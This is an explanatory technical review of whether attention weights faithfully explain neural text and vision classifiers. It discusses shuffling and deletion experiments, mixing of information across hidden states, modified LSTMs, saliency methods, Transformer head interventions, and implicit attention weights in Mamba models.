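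Real hidden states are less uniform than this. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found that LSTM states had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 to 0.77 with their mean, depending on the dataset. They gave this as a reason why shuffling changes so little.

In the example, the weights don't affect the prediction, so a heat map that highlights "great" displays values that made no difference. But the word "great" may still be the reason for the prediction. The LSTM may have spread information from that word across all three states, and deleting the word would then change all of them and could reverse the result. Shuffling the weights can show that they did not matter for a text, but it leaves the states unchanged, so it can't show whether the highlighted word mattered.

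Consistent with this account, Jain and Wallace report that attention weights on the averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, did better on these tests too.

Confident predictions also make alternative weights easier to find. The film review's probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, and any score below −3.9, even −20, keeps the probability within the tolerance. Some of the alternative weights may therefore change the score a great deal, because the logistic function turns that change into a very small change in probability.

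### Alternatives without similar states

Different weights can give the same prediction even when the states are very different. Suppose three states have scores of 4, 1 and −2. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a total of 1, as do weights of 0, 1 and 0, so the probability is 0.73 both times. The JSD between the two sets is at its maximum because no position has nonzero weight in both. The prediction still depends heavily on the weights. Shuffling the first set to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 raises the probability to 0.92, and shuffling it to 0, 0.5 and 0.5 lowers it to 0.38.

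For this reason, the shuffling test seems to be better evidence than the search. One carefully chosen alternative shows little about whether the weights matter, but if the median change in output over 100 random orders is small, it hardly matters which word in that text gets which weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that we should expect to find alternative weights that give the same prediction in a two-class task. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the model reduces 179 weighted states to a single number, and many combinations give the same number. Question answering leaves less freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace show for those tasks select another occurrence of the right kind of word. For example, in one of the artificial stories, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is.

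Even the attention layer's full output vector may not determine the weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that it doesn't when a text has more positions than the rank of the vectors being summed (the number of independent directions among them). The diabetes summaries average 1,858 tokens and the hidden states have at most a few hundred entries, so the same argument rules out unique weights there. But the search mostly failed to find distant alternatives for positive cases. Weights can't be negative, which can keep all the alternatives close to the original.

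*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis covers only how a layer uses its weights, not how it computes them. In a Transformer, the size of the keys limits which weights the layer can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, try to remove the ambiguity. They discard the part of the weights that affects neither the weighted sum nor the total of the weights, and call the remainder efficient attention. Suppose three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a weighted sum of 0.15, and so do weights of 0.85, 0.15 and 0. Efficient attention is 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09 in both cases.

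The negative number contradicts the claim that efficient attention is always a probability distribution. Efficient attention is unique for a given weighted sum, but different sums can still lead to the same prediction. It also gives the second position a weight of 0.33 when the layer may have given that position only 0.05, so it is no longer a record of what the layer computed.

### Whether weights can be swapped

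Wiegreffe and Pinter had two objections to the uniqueness argument. One is that a trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the model learned to work with that component's output. Jain and Wallace disconnected the component and chose new weights for each text separately, so they never showed that any single trained model would produce those weights. They had acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce the alternatives. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, cites a 2021 paper that goes further and calls the manipulation meaningless, because a model with altered attention weights no longer counts as a trained model.

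Vashishth and colleagues' IMDB results support the point that a model's parts adapt to one another. Imposing equal weights only at test time lowers accuracy by 6.3 points, but training the model with equal weights lowers it by only 0.8.

Still, "meaningless" is too strong, because changing one internal quantity while holding the others fixed is a normal way to test whether an output depends on it. If the prediction stays the same even with weights that the final layer never received in training, it can't depend much on the original ones. The objection works better against the claim that the alternative weights are equally plausible explanations, because the model computed only one of the two heat maps.

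The other objection is that attention may provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", either word is enough for a classifier to reach the same verdict, and a heat map that highlights one isn't wrong just because another heat map could highlight the other. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection and replied that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. In a sharper reply, presented in the joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), Jain later accepted that several valid causes may exist but asked whether attention shows which one the model used.

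That question is hard to avoid for anyone who wants a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that requiring uniqueness makes sense for faithful explanations, but they reject the requirement for explanations that only need to be plausible.

### Equal weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using the two-class tasks. The simplest used equal weights, which made little difference on 20 Newsgroups and a larger difference on diabetes. The F1 score also fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News (business versus world news), and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia (acute versus chronic).

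Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their further tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but people can also draw heat maps for models that don't need their attention weights, and the maps don't show that the weights are unnecessary. Jain and Wallace's practical warning still applies to those tasks.

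Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much attention weights vary by chance. They trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters, and compared their attention weights with the original model's. On SST the weights were surprisingly similar. For diabetes summaries in the negative class, they varied so much between seeds that the distant alternatives Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable.

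This result can also be evidence against attention. If eight equally good models highlight different words in the same text, we can learn little about the text from one model's heat map. The heat map may still be faithful to the model that produced it, because the eight models may actually use different words.

Stable weights are not necessarily faithful either. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared the attention weights in a fake-speech detector with the effects of interventions. The correlation was 0.62 for replayed recordings. For synthetic speech it was −0.28 and not statistically significant, although the weights were numerically stable in both conditions. These figures rest on little data, since a correlation of 0.62 with the reported p-value of 0.03 implies only about a dozen data points.

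### Models trained to diverge

To meet their own objection about swapped weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, the training minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $\hat y_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the original model's prediction and weights, and $\hat y_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are those of the new, "adversarial" model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the one-sided measure from which the JSD is built. A larger $\lambda$ rewards bigger differences in the weights. One set of parameters has to work for every text, so the model can't pick convenient weights for each text separately.

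The table shows the adversarial models with the highest F1 score among those whose weights had an average JSD of at least 0.4 from the original model's.

| Task | F1, original | F1, adversarial | Average TVD | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

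These models are about as accurate as the originals, and their weights differ from the originals' by more than (0.9, 0.1) differs from (0.1, 0.9). Training the weights to diverge made the predictions match only slightly less closely. With $\lambda$ set to zero, so that the IMDB model only had to imitate the predictions, the average TVD was 0.011, compared with 0.014 in the table.

On some tasks, moving the attention weights further from the original also changed the predictions more. On diabetes, a JSD of 0.646 raised the TVD to 0.051 and lowered the F1 score to 0.690. On SST, a JSD of 0.623 came with a TVD of 0.038, barely more than the 0.032 of a model trained only to imitate. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the extent of the manipulation in Jain and Wallace's experiment "a considerable exaggeration".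 In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the earlier method moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained model still gave several words weights above 0.1.

An adversarial model is a different model from the original, with its own hidden states as well as its own weights. Its existence shows that the task and the design don't force the weights onto particular words. The experiment can't show whether the original model's weights are faithful to that model.

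### Weights reused in a model without context

For the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with the averaging encoder and imposed ready-made weights on this simpler model during both training and testing. If the weights identify words that matter for the task, they should help a model that has no access to context.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
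| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself on all four tasks. On diabetes, the simple model with the LSTM's weights (0.753) also outperformed an LSTM with equal weights (0.706). This is good evidence that the LSTM's learned weights are not arbitrary.

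The adversarial weights were poor guides on three of the four tasks, and on SST and IMDB they were much worse than equal weights. They came from more extreme models than those in the previous table. The diabetes model had an F1 score of only 0.690, which may explain part of the poor result on that task. But the adversarial models for SST and IMDB scored 0.815 and 0.905, so weights that worked well inside those LSTMs were nearly useless outside them. Anemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the dataset having mostly positive cases and to the adversarial weights being closer to the original.

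The test measures usefulness, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. The LSTM processed the whole text before its attention layer computed the weights, so the weights can carry information about context. For instance, a network could put its weight on praise in reviews it classifies as positive and on complaints in the others. Such weights would help the simple model even if the LSTM's own prediction hardly depended on them.

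Attention weights that work badly in the simple model can still be faithful to the LSTM they came from. An adversarial LSTM may have moved the information about "brilliant" into the hidden state at the next comma and put its weight there. The weight would then correctly show which state the LSTM used, but the simple model would have only the comma at that position.

### Common ground

The two sides' conclusions were closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist even under consistent training, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) added that the alternatives are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that the answer depends on the task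 and dataset.

Jain and Wiegreffe agree in their joint talk that both searches found alternative weights, with varying success, and that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. Jain also accepts that the trained attention component is the right thing to study, rather than a single set of weights, but asks why papers then present heat maps of a handful of examples.

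The learned weights' success in the simple model shows that they carry usable information about which words matter for a task. Low weights are less informative. According to Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model may still use an input that receives little attention.

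## Removing attended states, and states that mix their inputs

Shuffling an attention layer's weights tests whether they matter as a whole. Researchers can also test the positions highlighted in a heat map by deleting those with the largest weights and checking whether the model's decision changes. If those positions were the reason for the decision, deleting a few should change it.

### Deleting the most heavily weighted states

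In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran this test on text classifiers. To delete a position, they set its attention weight to zero and divided the other weights by their sum, so that they again totaled one. Without the second step, the weighted sum would have shrunk toward zero, giving the final layer vectors unlike any it had received in training. They did not change the hidden states, so the test covers only whether the weights rank the *states* correctly. They call this a low standard of interpretability because it leaves out everything that happens before the attention layer.

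Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" whenever the weighted total of its states' scores is above zero.

| State | Weight | Score | Weight times score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The total is 0.5. Deleting A, which has the largest weight, raises the total to 0.8, because the weights of B and C become 0.6 and 0.4. Deleting states in order of weight changes the decision only after the second deletion, which removes B. Deleting B first changes the decision with one deletion, because the total falls to −0.14.

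The real classifiers sorted questions by topic (Yahoo Answers) or predicted the rating that came with a review (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp), with five or ten possible answers. In the hierarchical models, the final attention layer weights sentences. When these models used a bidirectional GRU as the encoder, deleting the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision in 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, and deleting another sentence chosen at random changed it in 2% to 5%. The "flat" models have a single attention layer over all the words. The table shows the percentage of texts in which deleting one word's state changed these models' decisions.

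| Encoder | State deleted | Yahoo | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Random | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Recurrent | Largest weight | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Recurrent | Largest weight times gradient | 13.8 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| None | Random | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| None | Largest weight | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |
| None | Largest weight times gradient | 21.2 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 28.6 |

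The largest weight is a much better guide than chance, but in most texts deleting the state with that weight doesn't change the decision. That alone is not a strong objection to attention, since the rest of the text may be enough to produce the same decision.

Serrano and Smith therefore also deleted states one at a time, in order of importance, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few deletions. They compared the ranking by weight with a random ranking and two rankings that use a gradient, which is how fast the probability of the predicted class changes with each attention weight. The first ranks states by the gradient alone. Because the final layer is linear, the gradient measures how strongly a state favors the predicted class over the others, which the weight does not measure. In the example, this ranking puts B first. The second multiplies the gradient by the weight,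 which gives roughly the state's contribution to the decision.

Ranking by attention weight often took fewer deletions to change the decision than random ranking, but usually more than ranking by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions than the attention ranking in more than half of the texts. In all 16, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The gradient ranking's advantage lies in texts that need several deletions. In 14 of the 24 models with or without an encoder, deleting only its top-ranked item changed the decision less often than deleting only the item with the highest attention weight.

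None of the rankings gave short explanations for the flat recurrent models. These models typically weight hundreds of words, and their decisions often didn't change until a large fraction of the states had been removed. Decisions changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with its close neighbors, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, the weights also ranked the states about as well as the gradient did, or better.

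Brittleness explains part of that difference, since random deletions also changed decisions sooner in the models without an encoder. But brittleness would reduce the deletions needed under every ranking, so it doesn't obviously explain why attention caught up with the gradient. Serrano and Smith suspect that the recurrent encoder spreads the information from a few telling words across many states. Removing the encoder prevents this but lowers accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points in the flat models.

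### From the hidden state back to the word

The attention layer assigns a weight to the hidden state at each position, but the heat map shows that weight on the word at that position. This is correct only if the state mostly contains information from that word, and training a recurrent encoder to classify text does not specifically encourage this.

Take the two-word review "superb film" and an encoder whose state is a single number:

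$$h_t = 0.9\, h_{t-1} + x_t .$$

If "superb" has an input value of 2 and "film" has 0.1, the states are 2 and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.9. The attention layer gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the weighted sum is 0.4 + 1.52 = 1.92, and the heat map mostly highlights "film".

Since this encoder is linear, its implicit weights $w_{t,j}$ show how much of each word is in each state. Substituting them into the attention layer's sum gives

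$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_j \Big(\sum_{t \ge j} \alpha_t\, w_{t,j}\Big) x_j .$$

The expression in parentheses is the total weight on word $j$ over all its routes. For "superb" it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, and for "film" it is 0.8. Multiplying these weights by the input values gives contributions of 1.84 and 0.08. "Superb" therefore supplies 96% of the sum, although the heat map gives it 20%.

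The example also shows why deleting states can have so little effect.

| Change | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| None | 1.92 |
| Delete the state at "superb" | 1.90 |
| Delete the state at "film" | 2.00 |
| Delete the word "superb" from the text | 0.10 |
| Delete the word "film" from the text | 2.00 |

The word "superb" is necessary, but neither state is, because each contains the information from that word. An LSTM mixes its inputs in the same way, but its nonlinear steps prevent an exact split like this one. A bidirectional LSTM also carries information backward from later words.

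In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used gradients to measure how widely the influence on each state is spread over the input. They expressed the spread as a normalised entropy, which is 0 if a single word influences a state and 1 if all words influence it equally. For bidirectional LSTMs, the average was 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. In a review of 179 words, equal influence from about 40 words would give 0.71. Transformers mix their inputs too, with averages of 0.76, 0.48 and 0.73 on the same datasets.

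The attention weights also correlated more strongly with the importance of the states than with the importance of the words. Some researchers had hoped that sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero, would give clearer explanations. On IMDB, Meister and colleagues found that the sparser the weights were, the less they agreed with the importance of the words. Sparse attention narrows the list of states, but a short list is of limited use if each state depends on dozens of words.

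### Training the states apart

If mixing is the cause, an encoder that mixes less should have more informative weights. Mohankumar and colleagues tried to build such an encoder by making an LSTM's states less alike. They call the states' average cosine similarity to their mean *conicity*. Their diversity LSTM adds conicity to the training loss to penalize similar states. At each update, their orthogonal LSTM subtracts from the new state its component along the average of the earlier states.

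The table gives accuracy in percent, with conicity in parentheses. The last column is for a model with attention that processes each word separately.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 (0.68) | 80.0 (0.20) | 80.1 (0.28) | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.7 (0.18) | 88.3 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 (0.61) | 92.0 (0.08) | 87.1 (0.12) | 85.4 |
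| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78.2 (0.56) | 77.0 (0.12) | 76.5 (0.27) | 75.4 |
| News questions (CNN) | 63.1 (0.45) | 58.2 (0.06) | 54.3 (0.07) | 37.4 |

The modified LSTMs lose little accuracy on most tasks but a substantial amount on news questions. On SST and IMDB, they are hardly better than the model without context, so they may be easier to explain partly because they have lost most of what the LSTM added.

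The new weights did much better on the earlier tests. Shuffling them changed the output significantly, and deleting states in order of weight changed the decision much sooner than in the ordinary LSTM. The weights' correlation with the gradient rose on 13 of 14 tasks and fell slightly on SNLI. On Amazon reviews, for example, it rose from 0.43 to 0.77. These are Pearson correlations, which Mohankumar and colleagues preferred to Kendall's τ because of the noise among unimportant words.

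The shuffling result is nearly guaranteed, though, because exchanging weights usually changes the sum when the states are very different. Different states can still mix their inputs. An encoder could store "superb" in one dimension of the state at "superb" and in another dimension of the state at "film". The two states would then be orthogonal, but the heat map would still highlight the wrong word.

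Tests that involve the words themselves are therefore more informative. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to select a small set of words from which the classifier could still make accurate predictions. On SST, the share of attention on those words rose from 35% in the ordinary LSTM to 62% in the diversity LSTM, even though the words selected for the diversity LSTM made up a smaller part of the text. On Yelp, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens, its share of attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Fifteen annotators with computer science degrees also compared heat maps from the two models. The majority preferred the diversity LSTM's in 72% of Yelp reviews and 62% of SNLI pairs, which is evidence only that its heat maps are more plausible.

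### Tying each state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed mixing more directly, by giving the encoder a reason to retain each word at its own position. One method, tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each state and the vector $e_t$ of its word:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another hides 15% of the words and trains the encoder to predict them from context while it also learns to classify. A simpler method, concatenation, just appends the word's vector to its state.

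The table shows F1 scores in percent with the learned weights, followed by the change when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled those weights.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Concatenation | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2, −5.0 | 83.7, −4.7 | 83.5, −18.0 | 82.8, −15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9, −3.9 | 95.9, −2.6 | 95.0, −14.6 | 95.2, −6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9, −14.1 | 91.3, −28.2 | 91.4, −43.2 | 91.5, −66.0 |
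| IMDB | 88.3, −13.4 | 88.3, −14.0 | 87.1, −43.3 | 87.5, −26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4, −22.4 | 92.8, −22.2 | 91.3, −27.6 | 89.7, −37.7 |

Tying makes the predictions depend much more on the weights and lowers performance by at most 1.2 points. Concatenation mostly makes no difference, probably because the final layer can ignore the appended vector and keep using the mixed state.

Tutek and Šnajder also estimated how much information the states retain about their own words. On SST, the estimate rose from 2.3 to 4.9 with tying. It rose to 5.1 when they added the word's vector to the state, yet that method did about as well as concatenation in the shuffling test. A state can contain its own word in full and still contain the other words, so the encoder has to keep the other words out as well as retain the state's own.

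This is clearer when the final layer turns each state on its own into a prediction, which it can do because it is linear. In one example from SST, almost every state of the ordinary LSTM gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, even at neutral words. With tying, the probabilities at neutral words moved close to 0.5, or undecided. Across AG News, the average probability from a single state fell from 0.89 to 0.62. One would expect this if the information about the decision stays with the words that carry it.

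Tutek and Šnajder also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with adversarial models. When the encoder had learned to predict hidden words, moving the weights away from the original usually changed the predictions more than it did without that training. They drew few conclusions from this because nobody knew which alternative weights were reasonable explanations. They caution that their methods are not foolproof and that most of these datasets lack human annotations of the relevant words.

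Their preliminary results for deeper networks matter for current recurrent models, which have many layers. On SST, shuffling lowered an ordinary LSTM's score by 5.0 points with one layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. With tying, the drop was still 13.9 points with three layers. Mixing probably accumulates with depth, and a word-level remedy seems to counteract some of it.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) proposes *Task-Scaling*, which rescales the attention weights with learned scores for the words themselves, without changing the encoder. In 17 of 18 comparisons, Task-Scaling reduced how many of the top-ranked words had to be deleted to change the model's decision. On tweets about drug side effects, it reduced the share from 77% of the words to 34% when words were ranked by attention weight multiplied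 by its gradient.

### Interventions on Transformers

A Transformer has many attention layers, so researchers can delete a single weight, a whole head or a piece of the input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that switch off heads. Some heads have specialised functions and matter a great deal, while many others can be removed with little loss. Backup heads can take over when another head is missing, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the deleted head. A large effect can also mislead, because deletion may put the model into internal states that never occur in normal use.

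Where the deletion happens also matters. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Its main method deletes one step from the text, runs the model again and measures how much less probable the later steps become. An exploratory version that needs less computation sets the attention weights on that step to zero in a single layer. The two are not equivalent, because in the exploratory version the states at later positions may already contain information about the step from earlier layers. This is the same problem as in the "superb film" example, but it involves layers as well as positions.

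In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention instead of deleting it. They added a constant to the pre-softmax scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head and layer of language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. At the strongest setting, the average weight on such tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

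GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though in only two runs. Inserting a comma at a clause boundary harmed GPT-2's later predictions less than inserting a random content word did. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain, and that the amount of attention they receive mostly describes the computation rather than causing it.

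The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Dangal and Shakya call the experiment's outcome "degradation" but don't define it there. Elsewhere in the paper, the word means the decline of attention with distance, which is not a measure of behavior. They checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the results they stress include much longer distances. A uniform push on every head may also help some heads and disrupt others. Even if extra attention to function words doesn't help, the model may still need the attention those words already received.

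Dangal and Shakya also gave the models four facts with invented names and tested whether the right name ranked first. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They say this contradicts the idea that a decline in attention limits retrieval. But the results seem to fit that idea, because attention declined faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the model that did worse. Two models are too few to settle the question either way.

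The general lesson about mixed states also applies to recurrent models, but the interventions are harder to carry out. In a Transformer, setting a single attention score to minus infinity stops one position from attending to another in that head. In a recurrence, the weights share factors, so no gate controls only one pair of positions. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) sets entries of Mamba's implicit weight matrix to zero, while *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that cutting a single connection between two tokens can be hard.

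### Saliency methods as the alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why a developer who wants to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction would use attention rather than saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. Saliency methods score each input word by its effect on the output, and they usually follow the computation all the way from the words to the prediction. Attention weights describe one point along the way, where each state may already mix information from several words. Researchers even judge attention by its agreement with gradients, so it is unclear why they don't just use the gradients. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

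Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. For example, the output $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ is more sensitive to $x_1$, but when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 4$, its whole value of 2 comes from $x_2$. The gradient measures sensitivity, and the gradient times the input measures saliency. In the "superb film" example with the attention weights held fixed, gradient times input gives 1.84 for "superb" and 0.08 for "film", which are their exact contributions and which the heat map did not show.

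This argument is strong for that developer and that question. But real networks are not linear, and Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, that deleting words can produce unnatural inputs, and that one score per word is an explanation only in a narrow sense. They also consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate research subject.

Unlike saliency scores, which only connect the inputs to the output, attention weights contain some information about the route between them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying language models' internal workings, describes results in which early feedforward layers process a fact at the position of its subject, and attention later moves the information to the final token. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained a model to use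 sparser attention and traced how the word "large" led it to produce the opposite, "small". Five query–key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the measured effect directly from the position of "large" to the position of the answer.

Both cases needed more than a heat map, because the weights show that one position contributed to another but not what it contributed. In "superb film", the weight of 0.8 correctly shows that the classifier took most of its information from the second state. To find out that this information was about "superb", one has to trace it back through the encoder.

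## Weights recovered from modern recurrent models as explanations

Models like Mamba seem to make such tracing unnecessary. Each implicit weight connects an output position directly to an input of the layer, with no mixed hidden state in between, and the weighted sum equals the recurrence's output exactly. If $x$ contains the inputs and $\alpha(x)$ is the matrix of implicit weights, then

$$y = \alpha(x)\,x .$$

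Ali and colleagues say each entry of this matrix captures how one input influences one output. On this view, the weights explain the layer by construction, because the layer used them to form its output.

### An exact sum whose weights depend on the input

The weak premise is that the weights stay fixed when the input changes. A simple counterexample is $y = x \cdot x$. If $x$ is 3, the output is 9 and the weight on the input is 3. If the weight stayed at 3, raising the input by 0.1 would add 0.3 to the output. It actually adds 0.61, because the weight rises too. The output's sensitivity to the input is the derivative $2x$, which is 6 here, twice the weight.

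The weight does give the correct effect of replacing $x$ with 0. The output falls by 9, which is the weight times the input. With several inputs, however, this works only for replacing all of them at once. For example, if $y = x_1 x_2$ with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$, the output is 10. We can describe this exactly with a weight of 5 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$, or with a weight of 0 on $x_1$ and 2 on $x_2$. The whole output comes from $x_1$ in the first description and from $x_2$ in the second, although replacing either input with 0 reduces the output to 0.

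Mamba's formula involves the same kind of choice. It treats the content at each position as the value, and the coefficients for decay, writing and reading as parts of the weight. If the state is 2 and a new word adds no content but has a decay factor of 0.1, the state drops to 0.2, and the weighted sum assigns all of it to earlier words. The new word's contribution is zero, even though deleting the word would make the state ten times as large.

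Treating the writing coefficient as fixed is mostly harmless, because the model computes it from the same position as the content. Decay and reading coefficients come from other positions, so treating them as fixed can hide the influence of entire words.

### What one layer's weights leave out

The weights are also an incomplete record of what the model added up, because they cover only the recurrence:

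- A short convolution mixes adjacent inputs before the recurrence, so the weight on one position partly applies to the positions just before it.
- A gate multiplies the recurrence's output. If it is near zero in some channel, that channel contributes almost nothing, however large its weights are.
- The inputs pass through SiLU, a nonlinear function that multiplies a number by its own logistic value, before they reach the recurrence.
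- Heat maps usually average the weights over hundreds of channels. Weights of 0.8 and −0.8 average to zero, although both channels pass the input on. Using absolute values avoids the cancellation but discards the signs.
- Later layers can amplify, reverse or ignore what this layer adds. The weights are also the same whichever class or next word the explanation is for.

A token's position can affect its weight as much as its content does. Ali and colleagues averaged a vision model's weights over a whole test set and found that the image patches closest to the classification token, from which the model predicts the class, had the most influence on that token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the implicit weights of the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B concentrate on the first token, more so in deeper layers. Transformers show a similar pattern. Such a token can have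 a large weight but contribute little, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separator tokens.

### Combining the layers

Ali and colleagues adapted attention rollout, a 2020 method for Transformers, to combine the weights of all layers. For each layer $\lambda$, they average the weight matrices over the $D$ channels and add the identity matrix $I$. They then multiply the results for all $\Lambda$ layers:

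$$\tilde\alpha^{\lambda} = I + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \alpha^{\lambda,d}, \qquad \rho = \tilde\alpha^{\Lambda} \cdots \tilde\alpha^{2}\,\tilde\alpha^{1}.$$

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the layer unchanged. The row of $\rho$ for the classification token becomes the heat map.

For example, consider a network with two layers and two positions. In the first layer, position 1 has an average weight of 0.5 on itself, and position 2 has 0.4 on position 1 and 0.2 on itself. In the second layer, position 2 has 0.5 on position 1 and 0.1 on itself. Adding the identity matrix raises these self-weights to 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. For the output at position 2, the final score of position 1 is 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.1 × 0.4 = 1.19, the sum over both routes through the network. The final score of position 2 is 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32.

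Rollout treats the network as a chain of fixed linear steps and leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply. It also fits Mamba less well than Transformers. A Transformer's softmax weights sum to one, so the residual connection always counts for half of each row. Mamba's weights have no fixed sum, and their scale may not match how much the layer adds to the residual path.

The other method, Mamba-Attribution, makes the heat map specific to a class. It multiplies each layer's average weights by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's output, sets negative products to zero, and combines the layers as in rollout. The gradient accounts for some of the gate's effect.

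### Tests on images

Ali and colleagues tested these methods on a small Vision Mamba model and compared the results with those of a small vision Transformer. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of an image's pixels in the order given by the heat map and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. "Positive" perturbation blacks out the most relevant pixels first. Accuracy should fall early if the heat map is good, so a smaller area is better. "Negative" perturbation starts with the least relevant pixels, so accuracy should stay high and a larger area is better.

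| Heat map | Positive, Mamba | Positive, Transformer | Negative, Mamba | Negative, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, averaged over layers | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 |

Mamba's raw weights look better than the Transformer's in one test and worse in the other. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its scores in both. They caution that the metrics are meant for comparing explanations of the same model, and that the results don't show that one model is more explainable than another.

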